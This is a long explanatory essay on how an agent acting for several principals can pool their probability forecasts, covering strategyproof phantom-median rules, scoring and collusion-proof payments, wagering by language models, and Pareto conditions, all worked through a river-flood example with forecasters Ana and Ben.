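With two forecasters, the ordinary median is the average, which either of them can shift by exaggerating. Adding fixed numbers to the reports before taking the median solves this. As Freeman and colleagues restate a 1980 theorem by Moulin, a continuous rule that pools n people's reports of one quantity and treats everyone alike is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of the n reports and n + 1 fixed numbers, called phantoms. The agent sets the phantoms before anyone reports. If the lowest phantom is 0 and the highest is 1, those two cancel out,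 and only the other n − 1 can affect the result.

Ana and Ben therefore share one phantom. If the agent sets it at 0.50, the median of 0.72, 0.02 and 0.50 is 0.50, and the agent lays sandbags. If the agent sets it at the historical rate of 0.10, the median is 0.10 and the agent does nothing. Neither forecaster can gain by exaggerating, but the phantom's value determines the decision. In both cases, the result would be the same if Ana honestly believed 0.51 or 0.99. A rule that is unaffected by exaggeration must also be unaffected by real differences in confidence, which is a serious drawback with so few forecasters.

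Spacing the phantoms evenly from 0 to 1 gives the only such rule that is also proportional, meaning that if 30 per cent of people say 1 and the rest say 0, the result is 0.30. For the epidemiologists it gives 0.6, the same figure they reached by exaggerating under a plain average, but now the agent also gets their honest reports.

The guarantee assumes single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has a favourite result and likes other results less the further they lie from it on either side. Without some such assumption, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies, and only dictatorial rules are strategyproof. The rule gives people no reason to hide the result they want, but that may not be what they believe. If Ben believes the probability is 0.30 but would hate to pay for sandbags, he wants the result to be zero and will report zero.

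### Several outcomes at once

Taking a median for each outcome separately fails because the medians may not add up to one. Freeman and colleagues solve this by starting all the phantoms at 0 and raising them together, on a schedule fixed in advance, until the medians sum to one.

In the version they call independent markets, the phantoms for two people sit at 0, t and 2t, and t rises. For Ana and Ben it stops at 0.41:

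- flood: the median of 0, 0.02, 0.41, 0.72 and 0.82 is 0.41
- gauge high, no flood: the median of 0, 0.08, 0.18, 0.41 and 0.82 is 0.18
- gauge low: the median of 0, 0.20, 0.41, 0.80 and 0.82 is 0.41

If Ana claims that a flood is certain, the pool does not change. Freeman and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by misreporting under any moving-phantom rule, provided each person's dissatisfaction is the sum of the gaps between the pool and their own probabilities across all outcomes.

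A lie by Ben illustrates the two steps of the proof. Suppose he reports 0 for a flood and 0.50 for each of the other outcomes. If the phantoms stay fixed, the only median that moves is the one for a high gauge without a flood. It rises from 0.18, which is Ben's real figure, to 0.41, and this adds 0.23 to his total gap. The medians now sum to 1.23, so the phantoms have to drop until each outcome gets one third. This second movement also totals 0.23, so it could at most cancel the harm from the first. Overall, Ben's total gap grows from 0.78 to 0.93.

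But the pooled probability of a flood has fallen from 0.41 to 0.33. If Ben cares only about that figure, because it alone triggers sandbags, his lie has worked. The theorem protects the agent against people who care about the whole distribution, but an agent that acts on a threshold for one event tends to attract people who care only about that event's probability.

The independent markets rule can also change a probability that everyone agrees on. If one person reports 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and another reports 0.8, 0 and 0.2, the rule gives the first outcome 0.6. Other schedules avoid this, but Freeman and colleagues show that only one moving-phantom rule is Pareto-optimal in general, meaning that no other division would suit someone better and nobody worse. That rule minimises the total gap between the pool and the reports, and it heavily favours majorities. If a hundred people are certain of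 one outcome and ninety-nine are certain of another, it gives the first outcome a probability of 1.

Freeman and colleagues asked whether any truthful rules exist besides moving-phantom rules. De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024) found some in *Truthful Budget Aggregation*. They also proved that the known limits on the fairness of moving-phantom rules apply to every truthful rule that is continuous and treats all people alike and all outcomes alike, so there is little point in searching that family for a fairer one.

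### Rules for thresholds

Many of the agent's questions are about a quantity, such as river height, and its decision depends on the chance that the quantity will pass some threshold. Laraki and Varloot (2021) design rules for this case in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*. They intend them for settings where nobody can pay forecasters by results because the event is too distant or too catastrophic. They also mention conflicts of interest on the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees.

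A rule is level-strategyproof if, for every point on the scale, no forecaster can bring the pooled probability of an outcome at or below that point closer to their own by misreporting. The agent therefore doesn't need to know in advance which point will matter. Laraki and Varloot prove that the level-strategyproof rules that treat all forecasters alike are exactly those that apply Moulin's median, at each point, to the forecasters' probabilities of an outcome at or below it. The phantoms may rise along the scale but never fall, so the pooled probabilities never fall either and form a proper distribution without rescaling.

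Two further conditions narrow the choice. Certainty preservation requires the pool to assign zero probability to an event if everyone does. This implies unanimity and keeps the phantoms constant along the scale. Plausibility preservation requires the pool to assign positive probability to any interval that everyone thinks possible. The only rules that satisfy both conditions and treat people alike take the k-th smallest reported value at every point, for some fixed k. Choosing the middle k gives the middlemost-cumulative. If the agent requires proportionality instead of plausibility preservation, the only remaining rule is the proportional-cumulative, whose phantoms are evenly spaced.

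If the outcomes are ordered from low gauge to high water to flood, Ana gives probability 0.20 to a low gauge and 0.28 to high water or lower, while Ben gives 0.80 and 0.98.

| Rule | Gauge low | Gauge high, no flood | Flood | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent markets | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 | Lay sandbags |
| Middlemost-cumulative, lower | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.72 | Evacuate |
| Middlemost-cumulative, upper | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | Do nothing |
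| Proportional-cumulative | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | Lay sandbags |

With an even number of forecasters there are two middlemost rules, and here one returns Ana's forecast and the other Ben's. More generally, whenever the forecasters rank in the same order from least to most worried at every point, a rule of this kind returns one person's forecast and discards the others. If two of three experts are certain of one outcome and the third is certain of another, the middlemost rule assigns zero probability to the third expert's outcome.

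The proportional-cumulative pool would give that minority a third. However, the zero in its last row rules out a high river staying within its banks, which Ana and Ben both think might happen. Laraki and Varloot consider this harmless if decisions depend only on thresholds. It would harm an agent that also updates, because a high reading would raise the pooled probability of a flood from 0.50 to 1.

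They also prove that some combinations of properties are impossible. The only level-strategyproof rules that also satisfy eventwise independence, the condition used to justify averaging, are dictatorial. On a continuous scale, no unanimous level-strategyproof rule always assigns positive probability to every event that at least one forecaster thinks possible. With four or more outcomes, any rule that preserves certainty and is strategyproof both for thresholds and for Freeman and colleagues' total gap is dictatorial. So the agent has to decide what its forecasters are likely to care about before it can choose a rule that gives them no incentive to misreport.

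### Paying for accuracy

The agent can keep the pool unchanged and pay forecasters by a proper scoring rule, but this prevents strategic reports only if the payment outweighs any interest the forecasters have in what the agent does.

If the agent pays $1,000 per point of score, the two lies that matter under the log pool would cost the liar, on average, the amounts shown in the table.

| Lie | Brier score | Log score |
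|---|---|---|
| Ben reports 0.0002 for a flood instead of 0.02 | $0.78 | $73 |
| Ana reports 0.85 instead of 0.72 | $27 | $55 |

Ben's lie barely changes his Brier score, because that score depends on absolute differences in probability, while the log pool responds to ratios. If an agent uses a log pool but pays forecasters by the Brier score, a forecaster can therefore veto an outcome and lose little pay. Even with the log score, Ana will lie if sandbags are worth more than $55 to her.

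Raising the payment reduces the temptation to shade a report but doesn't remove it. The penalty grows with the square of the lie, while the benefit grows in proportion to it, so a small enough lie still gains more than it loses. Suppose Ben gains $1 for each percentage point the linear pool falls. If he lowers his flood report by d points, he gains d/2 dollars from the pool, and on a yes-or-no question the Brier payment costs him 0.2d² dollars. He does best by shading his report 1.25 points. Doubling the payment halves the shading.

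If sandbags hold the water back, nobody can be sure whether there would have been a flood without them, so the agent may have no outcome to score the forecasts against. Using forecasters who have no stake in the decision is often cheaper than paying interested forecasters enough for accuracy to outweigh their stake.

### Forecasters who collude

Payments that give each person an incentive to report honestly can still reward a group for coordinating false reports. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, prove that for a yes-or-no event, every strictly proper scoring rule lets people with different forecasts coordinate on a common report that earns them more in total than honest reports would, whatever happens. The Brier and log scores have the same weakness with any number of outcomes.

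If Ana and Ben both submit the average of their forecasts, their scores improve by an average of 0.215 over honest reporting, whichever outcome occurs. At $1,000 a point, they share an extra $430 without risk. An agent that averages the reports would still get 0.37. An agent that uses the log pool would now get 0.37 instead of 0.1875, because the two reports are identical, and would lay sandbags. The profit grows with the square of the disagreement, so two people with forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 gain nine times as much as two people with forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6. An intermediary that collects the forecasts could take the profit without telling the forecasters.

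Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, give the example of three people who put the chance of rain at 40, 50 and 90 per cent. They are certain to profit if they all report the same figure, anywhere between about 54.6 and 63.7 per cent. The harm goes beyond that one payment, because the agent then can't tell that they disagreed, apply its own weights, or build a track record for any of them.

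With two forecasters there is a simple defence. The agent pays each the difference between their score and the other's, so the total is always zero. With three or more, two of them can still combine against the rest. Chun and Shachter had doubted that any contract could prevent this while keeping individuals honest, but Neyman and Roughgarden found one. Call one minus the Brier score a forecast's accuracy. With m forecasters, each receives

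own accuracy − (m − 1)² × accuracy of the others' average forecast + α × the others' average probability for what happened

where α is a constant that is either negative or large enough. Honesty remains best for each person alone, because the second and third terms don't depend on their own report. For any group acting together, the total payment depends only on the sum of their reports, and changing that sum always lowers the total under at least one outcome. The three people in the example get exactly the same total from three reports of 60 as from honest ones.

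This prevents forecasters from colluding for a guaranteed profit, but they can still collude to raise their expected pay. If three people each think rain has an even chance, each expects to earn 1.5 more if all three report that it is certain than if all three are honest. Neyman and Roughgarden leave open whether any strictly proper contract can prevent this too. Their contract also pays a forecaster less when the others are accurate, with the others' accuracy weighted by four in a group of three, which gives each forecaster a strong reason to withhold useful evidence. It does nothing to stop forecasters from misreporting because they have an interest in the sandbags.

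### Letting language models bet

In July 2026 Luo and colleagues published a mechanism for language models owned by different parties, where the agent can't inspect the models and their owners may want influence. Each model submits a prediction and a wager, and its wager becomes its weight in the pool. After the outcome it receives

wager × (own score − baseline from the others − c × wager)

where c is a constant. The baseline doesn't depend on the model's own report, so an honest prediction is best whatever the others do and however much it has bet. If the model expects to beat the baseline by A, its best wager is A/2c, and a model that expects to do worse should bet nothing. Older wagering schemes lacked this gradation, because a rational participant bet either nothing or as much as possible.

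In the first version, the baseline is the weighted average of the others' scores. A participant who knows the others' predictions can copy a mixture of them, bet a little, and profit whatever the outcome. The second version uses the score of the others' average prediction as the baseline. This removes the guaranteed profit, but a participant's expected payment can rise when a rival's forecast improves. In both versions the agent may pay out more than it takes in, but its maximum loss per question doesn't grow with the number of models.

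Participants wager according to the advantage they expect, which may reflect only their confidence and not their accuracy. If Ana and Ben each trust their own forecast, each expects to beat the other by the squared distance between their forecasts, 0.86. They therefore bet the same amount, and the pool returns to 0.37. Their wagers can diverge only once they learn from losing. The guarantees also assume that participants care only about the payout. If Ana doubled her wager to gain influence, the linear pool would rise to 0.49.

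Luo and colleagues tested the scheme on open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They left the models unchanged and trained a small network beside each one to set its wagers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the first version. For comparison, the last column gives the percentage for a central network that receives the internal states of all the models.

| Test | Equal weights | Wagers | Central network |
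|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research questions, four copies of one model, one copy given the relevant abstract | 71.7 | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| Medical exam questions, four different models | 76.5 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| General knowledge, four different models | 85.2 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| Medical research questions, four different models, one given a relevant and one an irrelevant abstract | 74.6 | 81.2 | 84.4 |

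The wagers recover most of what central control would achieve, and switching between the linear and the log pool made little difference. On a synthetic forecasting test, the scheme did worse as the group grew. When Luo and colleagues went from four copies to twelve, with only one informed, the wagered pool's error rose from 2.2 to 12.6, presumably because the small wagers from the eleven uninformed copies add up. The error rose from 1.3 to 1.8 for the central network and from 25.6 to 48.7 for equal weights.

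These experiments show that models can learn when to bet. None of the models tried to cheat, so the case for honesty depends entirely on the theorem and its assumption about participants' goals.

### Manipulation without a false report

Anyone who helps write the list of outcomes can change a log pool's result even when everyone reports honestly, because splitting an outcome lowers its total probability when the forecasters disagree about the parts. Suppose Ana thinks that if a flood comes, the probability that it comes before midnight is 0.95, while Ben puts it at 0.05. If Ben persuades the agent to list floods before and after midnight as separate outcomes, the total probability of a flood falls from 0.19 to 0.09. Ana could instead propose the earlier split of the low gauge by cause, which makes the agent lay sandbags, and either proposal would sound like a request for more detail.

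The linear pool is marginalization consistent, so the probability it gives an event does not depend on how the outcomes are split. For strategyproof rules, it sometimes does. The independent markets rule gives a flood a probability of 0.41 on the original list of outcomes and 0.50 if the agent asks only about flood or no flood. The proportional-cumulative rule gives 0.50 in both cases, because the split does not change any forecaster's probability that the threshold is passed.

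Forecasters can manipulate the linear pool by choosing when to share news. Suppose Ana runs the gauge and sees a high reading before anyone else. If she shares it immediately, the pool is 0.50 and the agent uses sandbags. If she waits until the agent has averaged the old forecasts, the pool becomes 0.74 and the agent evacuates. Waiting does her no harm if the reading is low, since a low reading rules out a flood either way. In general, delay favours a forecaster who expected the news and who, given that news, thinks the event is more likely than the others do. The log pool resists this because it is externally Bayesian, but only when everyone receives the news. Someone who lets only one forecaster hear a report can make the log pool give it too little weight.

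An agent can prevent most of these manipulations by procedure. It can publish the gauge automatically, settle the list before it knows anyone's views, and ask anyone who wants an extra distinction why it matters to the decision. It should also collect reports privately and at the same time, because Ana can work out that 0.85 is enough only if she knows what Ben has said.

### Signs of strategic reporting

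The agent can start by removing each forecaster in turn, or replacing their report with a milder one, to see whose report changes its decision. This test identifies reports worth questioning, but it can't distinguish an honest expert with strong evidence from a liar, and two people who exaggerate in opposite directions may conceal each other's exaggeration.

An agent can detect exaggeration from track records fairly quickly for common events but hardly at all for rare ones. If Ben says 0.0002 whenever he believes 0.02, there is a 36 per cent chance that fifty such seasons pass without a flood. The agent would need about 150 seasons for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a flood. It also can't tell from a track record whether exaggeration is strategic or ordinary overconfidence. To distinguish them, it can compare a person's forecasts on questions where it will act with their forecasts on similar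 questions where it won't. Forecasts that are extreme only where the agent will act are suspicious. This comparison misses anyone who exaggerates everywhere to keep a consistent record, and anyone who can't tell which questions the agent will act on will look honest on both kinds.

When people who used to disagree submit identical reports, they may be colluding, or they may have read the same news. Asking each of them separately for their evidence can help tell which. But colluders can also submit different false figures, and Chun and Shachter note that such cooperation is hard to detect and harder to prove.

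Manipulation of the list of outcomes or the timing of news leaves no trace in the forecasts, so the agent has to check for it in its own log. The agent should record who proposed each outcome, when each piece of news became available and when each forecaster received it, then rerun the pool on the plainer list and in the other order. If the act changes, the agent knows that the procedure determined the act, but it can't tell from the log alone whether anyone intended this.

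## Acting for people who share aims but disagree on the facts

Suppose Ana and Ben report honestly and both want to lose as little money as possible. The agent can still do something that both of them consider a mistake. They are offered a contract that pays 19 now, but they will owe 14 if the river floods and 100 if the gauge reads high without a flood. Overall, they gain 5 if there is a flood, lose 81 if the gauge reads high without one, and gain 19 if the gauge reads low.

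| Probabilities used | Expected gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 0.92 | Sign |
| Ben's | 0.72 | Sign |
| Linear pool | 0.82 | Sign |
| Log pool | −2.375 | Refuse |
| Multiplicative pool | 10.3 | Sign |

Ana and Ben would both sign, but an agent that uses the log pool refuses on their behalf.

### When everyone prefers the same option

The refusal violates ex ante Pareto, the condition that if every principal expects one option to be better than another, the agent ranks it higher too. ("Ex ante" means before anyone knows the outcome.) When the principals value outcomes alike, the linear pool always meets the condition, because its expected value for any option is the weighted average of theirs:

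pool's expected value = w₁ × first principal's expected value + … + wₙ × last principal's expected value

If every principal's figure is higher for one option than for another, the weighted average is higher too.

Majority voting on the facts can lead a group to approve a project that every member opposes, as Pettigrew (2016) points out in *On the accuracy of group credences*. Suppose three policymakers will each back a project only if three claims are all true. Each rejects a different claim, so all three oppose the project. But two of the three accept each claim, so a group that votes on the claims one by one approves it. An agent should therefore ask its principals for probabilities instead of yes-or-no judgments.

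A theorem in Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) implies that, among pools that return a single set of probabilities, only the linear pool always satisfies ex ante Pareto. For example, suppose a ticket pays 1 if there is a flood and 7 if the gauge is high without one. Ana values it at 0.72 + 7 × 0.08 = 1.28, and Ben values it at 0.02 + 7 × 0.18 = 1.28, so every weighted average of their forecasts also gives 1.28. The log pool gives 1.50, so an agent using it would pay 1.40 for a ticket that both principals think is worth less. The multiplicative pool gives 0.61, so an agent using it would sell the ticket for 0.70, which both think is too low. The multiplicative pool happened to be on the right side of the contract, but it fails here. Whenever a pool returns something other than a weighted average of the forecasts, somebody can design a bet on which the agent would act against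 the judgment of both principals.

The weights can change from one case to the next. Elkin and Pettigrew's proof shows only that the pooled forecast must always be some weighted average of the individual forecasts, although they state the result as if only linear pools with fixed weights could pass. An agent that always adopted the more worried forecaster's probabilities would also pass, even though its weights would keep changing. So would an agent that used the log pool with only two outcomes, because the result then always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts. The multiplicative pool and extremizing can both fail even with two outcomes, because they can go outside that range.

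The log pool's failures in the river example are also limited. With Ana and Ben's forecasts, an agent using it can turn down a deal they both want only if at least one of them expects to gain less than about 3 per cent of the difference between the best and worst payoffs. The contract's best and worst payoffs differ by 100, and the expected gains are below 1, or less than 1 per cent of that difference. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves more generally that approximate versions of the Pareto conditions lead to approximately linear pools. An agent that uses the log pool for other reasons should therefore look out for deals with small expected gains and large possible losses.

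Ex ante Pareto protects the principals only if they report what they believe, and people with shared aims may still exaggerate when a linear pool combines their forecasts. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) shows this for a group that invests its collective wealth. If Ana claims that a flood is certain and Ben is honest, the ticket is worth 1.14 under their average forecast. The agent would then sell it for 1.20, although both privately think it is worth 1.28.

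### Whether the refusal is a fault

Ana and Ben want the contract for opposite reasons. Ana expects a high river but thinks it would break the banks, in which case they would owe only 14. Ben thinks the banks would hold but expects the river to stay low. If Ana is right about the river and Ben is right about the banks, the gauge has a 0.80 chance of reading high and the banks have a 0.90 chance of holding, so the probability of owing 100 is 0.72 and the expected loss is about 54.

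Whether the agent should refuse therefore depends on how they reached their figures. Suppose Ana studied the rainfall, Ben surveyed the banks, and each would trust the other's work. Once they compared notes, neither would sign. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses this problem under the name "complementary ignorance", a term it takes from Mongin and Pivato. People may agree on an act only because each lacks what another knows, and an agent bound by their agreement has to go ahead anyway. (Earlier, Mongin (2017), in an article written in 1997, had objected more broadly to "spurious unanimity", in which people agree for conflicting reasons. That objection is stronger when their aims differ as well.)

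Pettigrew has a similar case about two historians working in different archives. Each has found one of two documents that together would prove a controversial theory. Each thinks the other has probably found nothing, so both consider the theory unlikely. A low probability accurately summarizes their opinions but poorly reflects what they know between them. Pettigrew suggests letting the historians learn each other's opinions and update before pooling, so that the result better reflects their combined knowledge. For the contract, the agent can likewise have Ana and Ben explain their forecasts to each other before asking them again.

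If Ana and Ben have seen the same evidence and still want to sign, the agent's refusal is much harder to defend. One could argue that Ana may be right about the river and Ben about the banks, a combination neither of them believes. Pooling the two premises separately allows for this and gives the contract an expected loss of 9.5. That would be a good reason to refuse if the agent were investing its own money or if a third person would bear the loss. But the money belongs to Ana and Ben, who both understand the contract, and the agent should at least tell them its doubts before turning down the offer.

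An agent that relies on the log pool refuses the contract whether or not Ana and Ben have exchanged information, so when refusing is the right choice, the agent makes it partly by luck.

### Accuracy and consent

Pettigrew proves a parallel result about accuracy, assuming everyone judges the pooled forecast by the same continuous proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. If the pool is not a weighted average of the forecasts, there is a weighted average that every forecaster expects to score better. If it is, at least one forecaster will expect any given alternative to score worse.

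The proof is easy to picture with the Brier score, under which a forecaster expects any other forecast to score worse than their own by the squared distance between the two. If Ana's and Ben's forecasts are drawn as points, their weighted averages form the straight line between them, and the log pool lies slightly off that line. Moving the log pool to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both forecasts, so Ana and Ben both expect it to score better. A forecast already on the line can't move without getting further from at least one of theirs.

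For the river, the nearest point gives Ana a weight of about 0.26, which produces probabilities of 0.20 for a flood, 0.15 for a high gauge without a flood and 0.65 for a low gauge. Ana and Ben both expect these probabilities to beat the log pool's, but by only 0.0017 on the Brier score, and the agent would still leave the sandbags in the shed. The theorem does not justify switching from the log pool to an equally weighted average, which Ben expects to score about 0.16 worse.

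The argument also needs Pettigrew's assumption that a forecast cannot be the group's if every member expects the same alternative to be more accurate. A broader requirement, that the group hold every opinion its members share, would be absurd. If three scientists put the chance of a rapid rise in sea level at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, they all deny that it is exactly 0.21, yet 0.21 could be a reasonable group figure. The assumption does rule out 0.1, because all three would expect 0.2 to be more accurate. Pettigrew's reason for the assumption is that a summary of the group's views should be judged only by its members' views.

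That reason is good when the members have to stand behind the number. Elkin and Pettigrew mention a scholarly community presenting its view to outsiders and a company whose liability depends on what it believed. An agent that spends Ana and Ben's money is in a similar position. But wanting everyone's consent can lead to the log pool as well as to averaging. Elkin and Pettigrew also consider executives who might object that the group's forecast is further from their own than it needs to be. The forecast with the smallest total distance from the members' forecasts is the equal-weight linear pool if one measures distance by squared differences, and the log pool if one uses a generalized form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is based on the logarithms of the probabilities.

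If only the truth matters, the members' expectations matter much less, because they are out of date as soon as the members hear one another. Before comparing opinions, the two doctors who are 97 and 96 per cent confident in a dose would each expect 96.5 per cent to be more accurate than 99.9. Afterwards, if their possible mistakes are independent, both should prefer the higher figure. Kinney (2022), in *Why Average When You Can Stack*, argues that if only accuracy matters, a group should, where it can, combine the statistical models behind its members' probabilities instead of averaging the probabilities. For the river, this would mean putting Ana's rainfall data and Ben's survey into one model. An agent that only has to predict the flood should do this if it can get the data, but one that has to justify its choice to both principals needs a pool they will accept.

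### Keeping every opinion

The agent could keep all the opinions in view when choosing an option, instead of settling on one set of probabilities as it has so far. The convex version keeps every weighted average of the forecasts, so for Ana and Ben the probability of a flood ranges from 0.02 to 0.72. The non-convex version keeps only the full distributions people actually gave, so the probability of a flood is either 0.02 or 0.72. For the river, the non-convex version has the advantage of preserving Ana and Ben's shared view that the banks and the height of the water are unrelated.

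Elkin's *Regret Averse Opinion Aggregation* uses a condition called No Regrets to support keeping every opinion. The group should never buy a bet for more than any member thinks it is worth, or sell one for less. Suppose a ticket pays 100 if there is a flood. With the linear pool, the agent would buy or sell it at 37. Ben would regret buying at that price because he values the ticket at 2, and Ana would regret selling because she values it at 72. An agent that keeps both opinions buys at 2 or less, sells at 72 or more, and otherwise doesn't trade. No single probability can satisfy No Regrets when the forecasters disagree.

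Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate the condition with Lisa and Stan, who are buying a used car together. Stan would pay $9,999 and Lisa only $6,000. They compromise on $8,000 and then learn from an appraiser that the car is worth at most $6,000. The story is persuasive because Lisa turned out to be right. If the car had been worth $9,999, a rule that kept them from paying more than $6,000 would have made them miss a bargain. Elkin also cites an experiment by Keller and colleagues in which pairs offered less than individuals did for a bet with unknown odds. This shows that groups can be cautious, but not that they benefit from it.

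An agent that keeps several opinions needs a way to choose between options. Two rules are common:

- Maximality rules out an option if some other option has a higher expected value on every set of probabilities the agent has kept. Anything left is permissible.
- The worst-case rule finds each option's lowest expected value across all the probabilities the agent has kept, then picks the option whose lowest value is highest.

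Both rules lead the agent to sign the contract, because the lowest expected gain is 0.72 and refusing gains nothing. More generally, both satisfy ex ante Pareto when the principals share their aims. Keeping the averages also makes no difference to either rule, because the expected value of an average always lies between Ana's and Ben's.

The sandbags are a harder choice. The agent's two thresholds fit a case where sandbags cost 10 and prevent 40 of the 100 in flood damage, while evacuating people and their property costs 46 and prevents all the damage.

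| Option | Loss if flood | Loss if no flood | Ana's expected loss | Ben's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 72 | 2 |
| Lay sandbags | 70 | 10 | 53.2 | 11.2 |
| Evacuate | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 |

Maximality permits all three options because none is better than another for both Ana and Ben. Ana ranks evacuation first, sandbags second and doing nothing last, and Ben ranks them in the reverse order. The worst-case rule picks evacuation, as Ana would, because its largest expected loss is 46, compared with 53.2 for sandbags and 72 for doing nothing. A flood never reduces the loss from any of these options, so the largest expected loss always comes from whoever thinks a flood is most likely.

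### What sets of opinions gain and cost

An agent that keeps every opinion can meet conditions that no single-probability pool can meet together. The convex set is non-dictatorial and satisfies unanimity preservation, eventwise independence, external Bayesianity and No Regrets, and the non-convex set also preserves agreed independence. These results are less impressive than they look, because Elkin and Pettigrew have to restate the conditions for sets, and the set meets them largely by leaving the disagreement unresolved. The agent still needs a decision rule in order to act, and choosing one brings back most of the difficulty.

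Maximality can leave the agent undecided, as the sandbag example shows. The worst-case rule can let a single forecaster determine the decision. If ten people put the probability of a flood at 0.02 and one puts it at 0.61, the agent evacuates, although the linear pool gives only about 0.07. Elkin and Pettigrew acknowledge that an agent using the set cannot reduce the weight of someone whose opinion is plainly unreasonable.

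There is also no agreed way to score a set of probabilities for accuracy. Several impossibility results show that no accuracy measure for sets is proper in the way the Brier score is. Under any such measure, an agent with certain sets would rate some alternative as more accurate than its own set. An agent that keeps every opinion can still score each forecaster separately, but it has no Brier score for the set to compare with the linear pool's, so it is harder to find out whether keeping every opinion is working.

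The agent can reduce the indecision by limiting the weights. *Aggregation of multiple prior opinions* shows that, when experts share the decision maker's aims and use the worst-case rule, a Pareto condition amounts to choosing a set of allowable weights and keeping every average they produce. *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions* proves that no other rule satisfies the Pareto condition in that setting if the decision maker's value for an option can depend only on the experts' values for it. The table shows how much difference the limits make for the river.

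| Ana's weight | Probability of a flood | Maximality permits | Worst-case rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.02 to 0.72 | Anything | Evacuate |
| 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.23 to 0.51 | Nothing or sandbags | Lay sandbags |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.265 to 0.475 | Sandbags only | Lay sandbags |

Ana and Ben may find it easier to agree on a range of weights than on one exact weight. Limiting the weights this way also keeps the set within their range of disagreement. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) derives the same limit from two Pareto-type conditions, for people who each have a single probability distribution.

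A different problem arises if the forecasters give ranges. In an example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025), a reform gains 30 if it succeeds and loses 70 if it fails, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 0.7. One politician puts that chance between 0.6 and 0.8, and another puts it between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. Yet the group would favour the reform if it kept only 0.8, which lies within the range of their opinions. Kurata and Nakamura therefore require the group to keep at least one weighted average for every combination of its members' opinions. An agent that narrows a set of probabilities must not keep only those that favour one option.

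### Choosing whether to act, hedge, wait or ask

The agent should first calculate each option's expected value using each principal's own estimates. If the same option is best by everyone's estimates, the agent should check whether the principals have shared their evidence with each other. If so, it should take that option. Otherwise, it should let them share their evidence and then ask for their estimates again, particularly when, as with the contract, they favor the same option for opposite reasons.

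If the principals favour different options, the agent should check which weights would change its choice. Under the linear pool, the agent chooses sandbags for any weight on Ana's forecast between about 0.33 and 0.83. If both principals accept weights within that range, the agent can choose sandbags without settling on an exact weight.

The agent should also consider whether it can wait for the gauge reading. Suppose there would still be time to evacuate afterward. The agent could then plan to evacuate if the gauge is high and do nothing if it is low. Ana expects this plan to lose 0.80 × 46 = 36.8, compared with 53.2 for laying sandbags now. Ben expects it to lose 0.20 × 46 = 9.2, compared with 11.2 for sandbags. Both prefer the plan, so an agent that considered only the three immediate options would violate ex ante Pareto by laying sandbags. But Ana and Ben have to agree to the plan before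 the reading, because if the gauge is high, Ben will put the chance of a flood at only 0.1 and will want to do nothing.

If the agent can't wait, it can hedge by choosing an option that nobody considers much worse than their favourite. Here that option is sandbags, which Ana expects to cost 7.2 more than her favourite, evacuation, and Ben expects to cost 9.2 more than his, doing nothing. Ana expects Ben's favourite to cost 26 more than her own, and Ben expects Ana's to cost 44 more than his.

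The agent should return the decision to its principals when there is no good hedge and the choice depends on weights they have not agreed on. If there were no sandbags, for example, the linear pool would favour evacuation once Ana's weight exceeded about 0.63. An agent that picked 0.60 or 0.65 on its own would in effect be choosing between its principals. If the agent might not be able to reach them on the night, they should agree on a default beforehand.

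The agent should keep a list of the offers it refused and ask the principals about them once they have shared their evidence. If they would still have accepted an offer, the agent was wrong to override them. If deals that everyone wanted keep losing money, the principals are probably agreeing because each is missing something another knows. An agent that keeps every opinion should also count how often maximality permits every option, and how often removing one person changes what the worst-case rule picks. If either happens regularly, the agent needs tighter limits on the weights.

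## Acting for people who disagree on both facts and aims

So far Ana and Ben have both wanted to lose as little money as possible. When principals also differ about what they want, the agent has to combine their aims as well as their probabilities. A utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. A person's expected utility for an option is the average of their utilities for its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

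### Harsanyi's theorem

If the principals agree about the facts, there is a standard answer. Harsanyi proved it in 1955 for principals and an agent who all maximize expected utility with the same probabilities. If the agent is indifferent between two options whenever every principal is, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

agent's utility of x = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + a constant

Suppose Ana and Ben both put the probability of a flood at 0.37. Sandbags would save Ana 40 if the flood came, but Ben would have to pay 10 for them whether or not it did. An agent that weights their interests equally lays the sandbags, because Ana's expected saving of 0.37 × 40 = 14.8 exceeds Ben's cost of 10. It would refuse only if Ben's interests had more than about 0.60 of the total weight.

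The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and as stated it even allows them to be zero or negative. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) shows how to rule out such weights by also requiring the agent to follow shared preferences and to prefer an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Philosophers dispute whether the theorem supports utilitarianism, since a utility function that describes someone's choices under risk may not measure how well their life goes.

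### A film that both want to see

The theorem fails when the principals disagree about the facts. Suppose Ana and Ben are thinking of going to the cinema but don't know whether the film is a comedy or a horror. Staying at home is worth zero to both.

| | If comedy | If horror | Probability of comedy | Expected utility of going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Ben | −2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
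| Average of the two | −0.5 | −0.5 | Any | −0.5 |

Both want to go, but whichever film it is, one of them will dislike it more than the other enjoys it. An agent that weights them equally therefore stays at home whatever probability it uses. Even an agent that adopted Ana's forecast would go only if it put more than about 0.71 of the weight on her enjoyment.

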